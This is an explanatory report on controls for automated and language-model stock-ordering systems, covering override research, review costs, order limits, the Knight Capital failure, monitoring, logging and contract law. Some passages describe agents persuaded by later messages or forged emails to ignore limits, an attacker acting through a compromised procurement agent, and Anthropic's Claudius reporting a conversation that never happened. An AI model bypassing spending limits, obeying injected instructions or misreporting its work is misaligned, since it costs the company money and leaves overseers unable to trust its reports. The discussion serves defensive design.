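In the trial, the merchants' changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130. Kesavan and colleagues take this as a sign that merchants had information the algorithm lacked. But some of the improvement could have come from merchants pulling absurdly high forecasts back to ordinary levels, which a program could also do.

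The information that helps a manager improve an order is often local. If a shop's freezer breaks, the manager should cancel the ice cream, however good the forecast is. A street festival is a reason to order more for that week only. If the records show stock that the shop doesn't have, the manager should correct the record, which would fix later orders too. If the manager only orders 60 units by hand, the system goes back to ordering nothing once they are sold.

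Most changes to company forecasts have weaker reasons behind them. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what happened. Planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Reductions helped much more often than increases.

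*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article about the four companies, all based in Britain, reports that planners at a food company changed 91% of its forecasts. At three of the companies (the food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products), the planners' changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. In more than a third of the increases, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. If the three companies had banned increases and kept the reductions, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

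That calculation overstates the benefit of a ban. A forecast can be too high by several hundred per cent but never too low by more than 100 per cent, so an average of percentage errors penalises increases more heavily. Forecasts that are too low may nevertheless reduce profit more. If a missing unit costs 3 and an excess unit costs 1, a forecast that is ten units too high usually costs less than one that is ten units too low. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend a ban, because planners need to raise forecasts for promotions.

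When planners at the fourth company, a retailer, increased forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But their forecasts were often estimates of how much stock would cover unusually high demand. If an ordering system treats such an estimate as expected demand and adds its own safety stock, the shop buys extra stock twice for the same risk.

Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some people made small changes to show they were doing their job. People tend to make large changes only with a good reason, because senior managers will notice if they go wrong. But fear of blame can also distort orders. If head office criticises a manager for empty shelves but never for waste, the manager has a reason to add a case to every order, whatever the forecast.

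### A language model's orders under review

The newest evidence is a classroom study in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers published their hypotheses in advance, then had 69 participants play a stock-ordering game based on real fashion sales, with one product at a time. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand and never holding leftover stock.

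| Who chose the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| A conventional formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| The same model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw the advice of both the formula and the model | 0.534 |

People who could change every order scored about 10% higher than the model alone, but those who gave it occasional guidance did not improve on its score. Baek and colleagues caution that a better way of giving guidance might narrow the difference.

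The extra profit came from the changes participants made to the model's orders. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The model sometimes made the same mistake, so participants ordered more. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. Baek and colleagues think people and the model helped each other because their reasoning was similar but not identical. Two copies of one model, like the agent and its supervisor in Anthropic's shop, may make too many of the same mistakes to help each other this way.

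The game shows that attentive people can improve a language model's orders. But each participant had charts for one product, no other orders waiting, and no forged emails to deal with. A tired buyer at the end of the day would probably do worse.

### Approving whatever appears

The retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. In a 40-hour week without breaks, each forecaster would have had about 22 seconds per forecast. The forecasters changed about 8% of the forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin also report a consultant's anecdotal observation that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts and approve the later ones with less scrutiny as they tire.

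The more careful research comes mainly from other fields, such as aviation and medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and act on its bad advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

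Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes the bias to how people divide their attention. If so, it would be hard to fix by telling a busy buyer to be careful. A more accurate system can even make the bias worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

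A good ordering system is accurate nearly all the time. If a buyer approves 300 orders a day and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a bad order appears about every three days, and a buyer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

A low override rate can mean either that the system is good or that reviewers aren't checking its orders carefully. Amazon's staff overrode only a small percentage of its algorithms' decisions in the early trials, which fits both explanations. A company could find out which is true by adding a few deliberately bad orders to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. It would need to block any they miss before those orders reach a supplier.

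There is little reason to think buyers are free of this bias, but a retailer can't use pilots' errors to estimate how many bad orders its buyers will miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the screen and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

### When review costs more than it saves

For cheap products that a shop orders often, skipping human review can be more profitable even if the system makes mistakes. Suppose a buyer costs 30 an hour and spends one minute checking each order, so each check costs 0.50. In the earlier example, the system orders 51 units and each leftover unit costs 1. If one order in 100 is twice as large as it should be, the 51 surplus units cost at most about 51, because the next order will be smaller. A buyer who catches half of these mistakes saves at most about 0.26 per order, which is about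 half the cost of checking.

The buyer may also cause losses. If the buyer is off sick and an order goes out a day late, the stock has to last eight days instead of seven. The expected shortfall rises from about 2.4 units to about 12. At 3 per missing unit, the increase costs about 30, which is as much as checking saves on more than 100 orders. A company can cover a regular one-day approval delay with slightly more safety stock, so a regular delay is much less harmful than an unpredictable one.

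The car-parts trials support this argument. Overrides lowered profit on older products in the first trial and on many less valuable products in the second. Review also takes staff time, which a trial that measures profit may not count. The drug company that Fildes and Goodwin studied held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

The calculation changes for rare, very expensive mistakes. If one order in 10,000 would lose 100,000, for instance because a factory has already made the goods, a buyer who catches half of these mistakes saves an average of 5 per order, ten times the cost of checking.

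Nobody knows whether buyers would catch half of the disastrous orders or a tenth. The field trials measured average profit across thousands of ordinary products, and a company could go a whole year without a disastrous order. The merchants were also improving forecasts, which is a different skill from spotting a carton entered as a single unit or a forged message about a delay. Zhao and colleagues explain that JD.com's 2025 trial deliberately favoured products with little human intervention, so it doesn't answer the question either.

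None of these studies had buyers check a language-model agent that was spending a real company's money. The failures at Nike, Cisco and Zillow don't show how many other mistakes people have stopped.

### What each arrangement can catch

A check is useful only if someone can still act on it. The deadline is often the supplier's cutoff for cancellations, which may be long before the goods arrive.

| Arrangement | When the check happens | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
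|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | Before the order goes out | A wrong quantity, or a local fact such as a broken freezer | Mistakes deep in a long queue, and orders that the system never proposed |
| Exception review | Before sending, if the system holds flagged orders, or before the cancellation deadline | An unusual quantity, price or supplier | Bad orders that look normal |
| Later audit | After sending, and often after delivery | Small errors that recur across many orders | A single costly mistake that nobody can reverse |

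If a bakery starts making bread an hour after a store orders it, only a check before the store sends the order can prevent waste from a mistake. An audit the next morning can still improve the following day's order. If shoes take nine months to make, a weekly audit might catch a mistake before the factory cuts any material, but this helps only if the contract allows the buyer to cancel.

Exception review, in which people see only the orders that a rule selects, makes better use of their attention, because a reviewer who sees ten orders a day can investigate each one. But its quality depends on that rule. If a forecast is 10% too high for every product, no single order may look strange enough to flag. An audit that compares a month of orders with a month of sales could find the pattern.

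*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates human approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. It also argues that people cannot approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. People can't approve every search and email, but a company can control spending without doing so. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, for example, the agent did its own research while a person handled the payments.

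Companies should audit the overrides as well as the system's orders, or they will not know which reviewers are helping. To do this, they need to know why each reviewer made a change. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, 69% of whom said their companies recorded the reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

An audit is also the most natural place to look for orders the system should have placed but didn't. Phantom stock can stop the system from ordering a product for months, and a buyer who only approves orders will never see the problem. Similarly, at the Stockholm café, a person could have approved every purchase the agent proposed and the display case would still have been empty.

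## What limits and monitoring does an unreviewed ordering system need?

A company that sends orders without human review can still catch bad ones. It can test the system before launch and use a separate program to hold an extreme order before it reaches the supplier. Other mistakes show up only after the order has gone out, or when goods the company needed never arrive.

### Testing before launch

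The cheapest test is a replay, in which the company runs the system on old records to see what it would have ordered. Amazon did this with the previous year's data. The company can also add deliberate faults, such as a carton of 12 entered as one unit, a sales file that arrives twice, or a supplier's email that gives a delivery time of six weeks instead of six days, and see which of the resulting orders get past the system's checks. A language-model agent needs several replays of the same weeks because it may order differently each time.

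The replay is followed by a parallel run, in which the system calculates orders from live data every day but buyers still place the real ones. When the system and a buyer disagree, the buyer may be wrong, so the company should wait to see what sells before counting the difference as an error.

A parallel run also has to be long enough for rare errors to appear. If the system gets one order in 200 badly wrong, there is a 61% chance that 100 orders will include no such error. That chance falls to 5% after about 600 orders.

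Even a long parallel run can't show how the system handles the results of its own mistakes, because the buyers' orders keep the stock at a sensible level. An agent that doesn't keep track of what it has already ordered might look competent for months. Only real orders can reveal this fault, which is a good reason to start with products where a mistake costs little.

Detergent is a sensible product to start with, since it sells steadily, keeps well and arrives within days. Chilled food and goods shipped by sea can be added later. If the company assigns a random half of its detergents to the system and leaves the rest with its buyers, it can compare the two groups fairly. It should also decide in advance which results would end the trial, because people who have worked on a system for a year will find reasons to excuse poor results.

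The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies in five countries wrote together, recommends the same gradual approach for agents. A company should widen an agent's access in stages, keep evaluating it, and reduce its autonomy if it fails. A new version of the model should go back at least one stage, even if the vendor calls the change minor.

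### Limits on what the system can order

An order limit is a fixed bound that the ordering system cannot exceed by itself. The product in the earlier example sells 20 units a day and the system orders every three days, so a normal order is about 60 units. Suppose the company holds any order above 180 units until a person has looked at it. If the supplier's delivery time rises from four days to six, the system orders 92 units, which goes through. If an agent misreads six days as six weeks, the system orders 827 units, and the order is held.

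A limit on order quantity can miss an error in the unit of measure. If the records treat a case of 12 as a single item, an order for 60 looks normal but brings 720. A spending limit would catch this if the price was right, because the order would cost 12 times as much as usual.

Another useful limit is weeks of cover, meaning how long the stock would last after the order arrived. The 827 units and the 100 already in the inventory position would last 6.6 weeks, compared with 1.4 weeks for the correct order. A single limit, such as three weeks, can work for both fast-selling and slow-selling products. The calculation has to use past sales, not the system's own forecast, because if the forecast jumps by mistake from 20 units a day to 200, an order for 1,400 units looks like one week's supply.

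Limits based on past sales will also hold up some good orders. Orders for products that sell mostly at Christmas will exceed the limits every year, and new products have no past sales to base a limit on. Somebody has to set temporary limits for both, and the company should record who set them and when they expire.

A company needs to limit its total outstanding commitments, meaning all goods ordered but not yet received or cancelled, as well as the quantity in each order. In the AutoVend simulation, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, and each order might have passed a quantity limit. A separate program should keep the total from its own list of sent orders, because an agent will leave out any order missing from its memory.

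A person should approve any new supplier before the first order. This makes it harder for someone to redirect the company's money with a forged email, and it rarely delays routine purchases, which go to suppliers the company already uses. A person should also approve any change to an existing supplier's bank details.

When an order exceeds a limit, the program can send part of it and hold the rest for review. For example, it could release the usual 60 units and hold the other 767. The shop then still receives stock if the reviewer is away for a day.

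All of these limits need to run outside the model, in a program between the ordering system and the supplier. If a spending limit of 1,000 is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, a later message may persuade the agent to ignore it. The agent should not be able to change the limits or reach the supplier by another route. A company credit card like Luna's at Andon Market lets the agent bypass the limits unless the card has its own.

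Caps on orders are a safety device, but they are also part of standard ordering rules. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes "capped base stock", an established rule that orders up to a target level but never more than a set amount at once. The conventional formula in Baek and colleagues' game also caps each order, to keep the flow of stock steady. Long and colleagues' Beer Game simulations, in which a fixed budget cut average costs, provide the evidence that a cap restrains agents.

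### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Share trading provides a precedent for hard limits on automated purchases. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The US securities regulator, the SEC, described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

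In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it bought so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the function. When the new orders reactivated the function, it kept sending orders long after the customers had received their shares.

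The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, and it lost more than $460 million. The basic fault was that the program did not count what it had already bought. A reorder program has the same fault if it checks only the stock on the shelf and orders more coffee every night until the truck comes.

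Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray trades, but had not connected it to the program that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit of around $2 million would have stopped the trading almost at once.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Its main monitoring screen depended on somebody watching it and did not display the limits. During the failure, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

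The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls against this kind of failure. Their systems must block orders that would put the firm over a set capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for Knight in its first case under the rule. The case is good evidence that a limit must be able to stop orders, but not that a legal requirement makes firms build one, since the rule was already in force.

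Stock ordering differs from share trading in several ways. A shop that orders overnight has hours to notice a mistake, and a wholesaler may telephone to ask whether it wants 3,000 gloves. Knight could sell its unwanted shares within days, whereas a retailer may never sell unwanted coats. The rule also protects other investors, since Knight's trades moved share prices for everyone, while an overstocked shop mostly hurts itself and perhaps its suppliers.

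The most important difference between a broker and a pharmacy is the harm done when a limit blocks a good order. A broker that stops trading for an hour loses some business, but a pharmacy that stops ordering may run out of medicine, so it can't assume that stopping is safe.

### Which orders should a person see?

Exception review needs a rule for choosing the orders that people look at. Spending on a review is worthwhile up to this amount:

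chance of a serious error × loss if it happens × chance that the reviewer catches it

Suppose an order has a 0.5% chance of being seriously wrong, the mistake would cost 40,000, and a reviewer would catch it 60% of the time. The company can justify spending 0.005 × 40,000 × 0.6 = 120 on the review. At 30 an hour, that pays for four hours of a buyer's time, including a call to the supplier. If the mistake would cost only 400, the company can justify spending 1.20, which pays for a little over two minutes of work.

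The loss from a mistaken order can be much smaller than the order's value. A shop that buys 40,000 worth of surplus detergent can sell it over the following months and order less next time, so it might lose 2,000 in storage and tied-up money. The same amount spent on surplus cut flowers could be a total loss. The loss is also smaller if the cancellation terms let the shop return the goods.

The 60% is the least certain figure, but planting bad orders in the review queue would give a rough estimate of it. If it were 10%, the two amounts would fall to 20 and 0.20, and a one-minute check of the cheaper order would then cost more than it saves.

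The chance of error also differs greatly between orders. A routine order may have a 0.5% chance of being wrong, but an order for ten times the usual quantity might have a 10% chance. At 10%, the rule justifies spending 24 even if the loss would be only 400, so it makes sense to flag unusual orders as well as expensive ones.

The Foley & Lardner lawyers recommend setting value and quantity thresholds above which the system must refer an order to a person, and writing these into the contract with the software vendor. But a company that sets its thresholds too low will overload its reviewers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the US government's standards body, compares this to an attack in which criminals send so many login requests to a victim's phone that the victim finally approves one. If an agent asks for permission too often, people may start to click "allow" without reading.

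### When a shortage harms people

For medicines and other essential goods, the loss in this rule must include harm to customers, as the shortage cost did in the earlier insulin example. A missed order that costs the pharmacy 400 in profit justifies spending only 1.20 to prevent it. If the shortage also puts a patient in hospital, at a cost of about 40,000 to the patient and the health service, the justified amount is over 120. Most of this loss will never appear in the pharmacy's accounts, so somebody has to add it to the calculation.

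Some harm is hard to put a price on, and people will disagree about the figure. The pharmacy can avoid part of that argument by setting a minimum stock that the system may not go below, whatever the formula recommends. It could also arrange a second supplier in advance.

Ordering too much can also hurt patients. If a medicine is scarce and one chain's system buys three months' supply, other pharmacies may have none. A pharmacy can therefore protect its own patients with a minimum stock and other pharmacies' patients with an order limit on scarce medicines. The same reasoning applies to baby milk, and to food in a village with one shop.

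Reviewers never see an order that the system failed to propose, so the company also needs an alert when an essential product's inventory position has fallen below its minimum and the system has not ordered any more.

### Checks after an order goes out

Many orders can be reversed for a while after the system sends them. If the supplier starts packing at noon, a company whose system runs at two in the morning has ten hours to look for mistakes. The company can also delay orders on purpose. For the product that sells 20 units a day, a fixed delay of one day adds less than one unit to the safety stock, although the shop has to order a day earlier. The delay is useful only if a person or program checks the orders during it.

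A program can also catch errors by comparing the item, quantity, price and delivery date in the supplier's confirmation with those in the order, and flagging any difference. If the buyer recorded 60 units and the supplier confirms 720, somebody has entered the wrong case size. A missing confirmation is also suspicious, because the supplier may never have received the order.

Duplicate orders often occur when the connection fails before the supplier replies to an order and the system sends it again. If the second attempt has a new order number, the supplier may deliver twice. The system should reuse the original number, and the supplier should reject any order whose number it has already accepted.

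This does not help when an agent forgets an order and writes a new one. Checking whether sales since the first order explain the second is better than comparing the two orders, because identical orders are normal for a shop that always buys 60 bags of coffee. If the shop has sold five bags since it last ordered 60, somebody should ask why it is ordering 60 more.

Phantom stock requires a different alert, for products that the records show in stock but that have stopped selling. The alert has to wait longer for slow products, which often go days without a sale. If customers arrive independently, a product expected to sell seven units has only about a one-in-1,100 chance of selling none. A product that averages one sale a day reaches seven expected sales in a week, while one that averages one sale a week takes seven weeks. In practice, customers don't arrive entirely independently, so false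 alarms will be more common than one in 1,100.

The expected sales must come from the weeks before the product stopped selling, because the latest forecast will already have fallen and an alert based on it might never go off.

Somebody then has to check the shelf. The shop also needs regular counts, because this alert won't trigger for a product that still has a few units left. A shop can't count 15,000 products every week, so it should start with those that triggered an alert, those that spoil quickly and those where a shortage would do the most harm.

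### Detecting a biased forecast

A forecast that is slightly too high each week may never produce an order that looks strange. Planners often check for this bias with a tracking signal, the sum of the forecast errors divided by their average size. The table shows five weeks in which the system forecast sales of 100.

| Week | Sales | Error | Sum of errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | −8 | −8 |
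| 2 | 88 | −12 | −20 |
| 3 | 85 | −15 | −35 |
| 4 | 90 | −10 | −45 |
| 5 | 80 | −20 | −65 |

The average error, ignoring the minus signs, is 65 / 5 = 13. The tracking signal is −65 / 13 = −5, which is outside the usual range of −4 to +4, so somebody should investigate. Perhaps a competitor has opened nearby, or the forecast still includes sales from a promotion that has ended.

The signal measures how consistently the forecast errs in one direction, not how large the errors are. If sales had been 99 in all five weeks, the signal would also have been −5. Its absolute value cannot exceed the number of weeks, so it takes at least five weeks to leave the range.

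It also gives false alarms. An unbiased forecast has a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong in the same direction five weeks in a row, so a shop with 15,000 products would get more than 900 false alarms. The company should also look at the size of the bias and what it costs. Running the same calculation on a whole product group helps too, because random errors partly cancel out while a shared bias remains.

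Censored demand can hide a bias completely, as it did for the greengrocer who sold out of tomatoes every day. The calculation should use estimated demand for days when a product sold out, or exclude those days.

Each alert also needs a deadline and a named person to deal with it. Knight's 97 emails went to a group of people, none of whom acted in time.

### Stopping the system and ordering by hand

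A stop control should close the program, block new orders, cancel orders that the supplier has not started on, and revoke the passwords or keys that the system uses. If it only closes the program, a second copy or an agent with a saved password might continue to buy. The person on duty needs the authority to use the control without first finding a director.

Stopping the system leaves limited time to order by hand before stock runs out. Suppose it is stopped just before placing an order, when the inventory position is 100 units, or five days' sales. If a new delivery takes four days, someone has to order by hand within about a day or the shelf will probably run empty.

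Few companies could order everything by hand that quickly, but at 20 seconds per product, staff could order the 500 most important products in less than three hours. For the rest, they could repeat the last normal order or ask suppliers to send a standard mix. They need a recent list of products, usual quantities and suppliers' telephone numbers, and a copy should be kept where ransomware can't reach it.

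The company should rehearse this with one product group on a quiet day. It may find that the only person who knew how to order by telephone has retired, or that the wholesaler no longer accepts telephone orders.

Sometimes stopping part of the system is enough. If an agent starts misreading emails, the company can switch it off and let the conventional formula continue with the last checked delivery times. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this graceful degradation. They also advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. For insulin, the safer default is probably to repeat the last normal order while waiting for an answer.

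An ordering system that has been stopped after a failure also needs checks before it restarts. In October 2026, three American agencies published incident practices for AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an organisation should pause similar agents as well as the one that failed, and should not restart until it has checked that its monitoring, logs and shutdown controls work. It should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but the advice on restarting also suits a retailer.

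The definition of "control incident" in these practices could mislead a retailer. It includes an unauthorised payment that the agent made on its own initiative, but not one caused by a forged email, because someone then instructed the agent. The company loses the same money in both cases, so its incident plan should cover both.

### What the log must hold

After a bad order, somebody should be able to find out exactly how it came about. For each order, the log needs to hold:

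- the order number and time, and the item, pack size, quantity, price, supplier and delivery date
- the data as it stood at that moment, including stock on hand, stock on order, recent sales and the lead time
- the forecast, the order-up-to level, and the quantity before rounding
- the version of the software or model, its settings and instructions, and who last changed them
- every limit that applied, and whether the order passed
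- who saw, changed or approved anything, and why
- the supplier's reply, any cancellation, and what arrived

The data has to be a copy from the time of the order. Otherwise, if somebody corrects the stock record the next day, the investigator will see the corrected figure and be unable to explain the order.

An agent given the same data may not place the same order, so the log must also store the messages it read, the tools it used, what those tools returned and what it wrote. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this log. Anthropic's Claudius, for example, described a conversation about restocking that never took place.

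The log should include orders that a limit blocked and days when the system decided to order nothing. Without a record of those days, nobody can investigate an empty shelf. The agent should not be able to edit the log, which may later serve as evidence in a dispute.

### Extra precautions for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a procurement agent as one example of the risks. In their scenario, a company gives the agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

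Permissions matter as much as limits. A hypothetical agent that restocks coffee needs to read the stock records and propose orders to approved suppliers, but it doesn't need to edit contracts or pay invoices. NIST staff recommend giving each agent narrow permissions that expire quickly, and its own identity so that people reading the logs can tell its actions from an employee's. For example, an agent could be allowed to spend up to 500 with one wholesaler until midnight.

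NIST has since published ten principles for agents' identities and permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. One is to keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

The cyber agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against the company's policy. Anthropic's experience with Seymour Cash in its shop is a reason for caution, at least when both agents run on the same model. A fixed limit is more dependable for anything the company can express as a number.

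More broadly, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that advice, an agent might restock an office fridge within a small budget but should not buy a hospital's medicines by itself.

### Which controls have evidence behind them?

The table matches each control with the failure it should catch. "Practice" marks a control that companies use or experts recommend, but that no trial has tested for unreviewed orders.

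| Control | Failure it should catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Poor quantities | Some support. Amazon's learned system did well in a replay and then in a live trial |
| Parallel run | Faults in live data | Practice |
| Launch by product group | Mistakes that build up once the system's own orders take effect | Practice |
| Limits on quantity, cover and commitments | Enormous or repeated orders | A budget cap worked in simulation. The rest is practice |
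| Approval of new suppliers | Forged or unsuitable suppliers | Practice |
| Exception review | Unusual or expensive orders | Field trials tested people's changes to forecasts and product ranges, not their ability to catch disasters |
| Confirmation and duplicate checks | Wrong case sizes, lost orders and double orders | Practice. US brokers must check for duplicates |
| Stock counts | Phantom stock | One comparison between two shops found higher sales after a count |
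| No-sales alerts | Phantom stock between counts | Practice. Cardiff University reports good results for a more elaborate model |
| Tracking signal | A lasting bias in the forecast | Practice |
| Stop control and manual process | A system that keeps failing, or an outage | Practice. Manual work kept some food moving during real cyberattacks |
| Logs and narrow permissions | Errors that nobody can explain, and misuse of an agent | Practice and official guidance |

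The lack of trials matters less for some controls than for others. A limit of 180 units will stop an order for 827 if the system can't bypass it, and no trial is needed to show that. A trial could measure how many good orders the limit would delay and how many empty shelves those delays would cause.

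## Who is responsible for an order that nobody approved?

Suppose a shop has no order limit, and its language-model agent orders 10,000 bottles of cleaning spray instead of the usual 100. At 5 a bottle, the order costs 50,000 instead of 500. The supplier's computer accepts it overnight, the warehouse ships the goods in the morning, and the shop discovers the mistake when the lorry arrives. The shop, the supplier or the vendor that sold the agent must bear the cost of 9,900 unwanted bottles.

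### Did the shop make a contract?

A purchase order is usually an offer to buy, which the supplier can accept by confirming the order or shipping the goods. A court in the United States would almost certainly reject an argument that the shop made no offer because nobody there knew about the order for 10,000 bottles.

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The Act's term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without human review, including both simple reorder rules and language models. The main rule, which Massachusetts adopted in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, is that two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* contains the same rule and leaves the contract's terms to ordinary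 law. The shop therefore probably has a contract, but it can still use the defences open to a human buyer who ordered too much.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers interstate and foreign trade, a court can't reject a contract just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. A shop that set up an agent to buy stock would find it hard to deny that the agent's order was attributable to the shop. It would have a better argument if a thief had stolen its password and placed the order.

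New York has its own statute. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, quotes a state appeals court that considers E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts part of New York law, even for deals within the state.

The Uniform Act also lets someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program cancel the order, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly. Its official commentary uses a similar example, in which a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100. The rule protects individuals who make their own mistakes, so it doesn't help a shop whose software made one.

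Another of the Act's rules might let the shop cancel the order. It applies if the shop and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, only the shop followed it, and the procedure would have caught the error. For example, their contract might require the supplier to telephone before accepting any order for more than 500 bottles.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, as under the American rules, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. This applies even if the software, like a language model, can respond differently to the same input.

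Under the Model Law, the shop and the supplier can agree in advance how to attribute the order. If they haven't, it is attributed to whoever used the system to place it. The guide's relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Here, they indicate that the order is the shop's, even if the agent runs on the vendor's computers. The shop can't avoid this by arguing that the order was unexpected or that the agent acted for itself, since UNCITRAL treats software as a tool with no legal personality.

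Who pays depends on more than attribution. The Model Law has an article on unexpected actions, which countries can leave out. Under it, the supplier can't rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. The article is optional because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing contract law could handle the problem.

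Suppose the shop has ordered about 100 bottles a week for two years. If the supplier's sales clerk saw an order for 10,000, they would probably suspect a mistake. They would have much less reason to suspect one if this were the shop's first order.

The shop might find it harder to show that it could not have expected the order. If its tests had once produced an order 100 times too large, the supplier could argue that the shop knew this might happen. A shop that never tested its agent would not necessarily be better off, because the question is what it could reasonably have expected. The article also covers interference by outsiders, so it might help a shop whose agent acted on a forged email.

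The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September has no column for the Model Law, so it doesn't show whether any country has adopted it. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes a separate model text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one.

Businesses can put similar rules in their contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). Their May version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

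### Can the shop escape because of the mistake?

Courts are reluctant to release a buyer from a contract over a mistake that only the buyer made, since the seller may have relied on the order. They are more willing if the seller knew about the mistake, but it is hard to say what a seller knew when its computer accepted the order and no employee saw it.

The best-known case on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a largely automatic program. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the offers on the exchange. That program stopped making new offers, and the existing ones ran out over the next six days.

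Because of the shortage of offers, the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was eventually B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the company's trading program could keep running if there were no other offers. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

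Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible. Its website carried a warning that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the courts held that the warning was not part of the contract. A supplier or buyer that wants a right to cancel absurd orders should therefore put it in the contract itself.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had bought by mistake. The court rejected this by four to one. Both programs had worked as designed and always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the code and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that.

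The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". What he had realised by then did not count, because the contracts already existed.

The majority also thought the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because their false assumption that the exchange would work properly was about the circumstances, not a term of the contract. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, if one side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

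Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the common-law rule did not apply but would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. He thought the majority's approach required the programmer to predict the future. He would have asked what a person would think on learning of the trades, and he found the answer in Boonen's email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He also gave weight to the fact that undoing the trades was easy and would not harm anyone who had relied on them.

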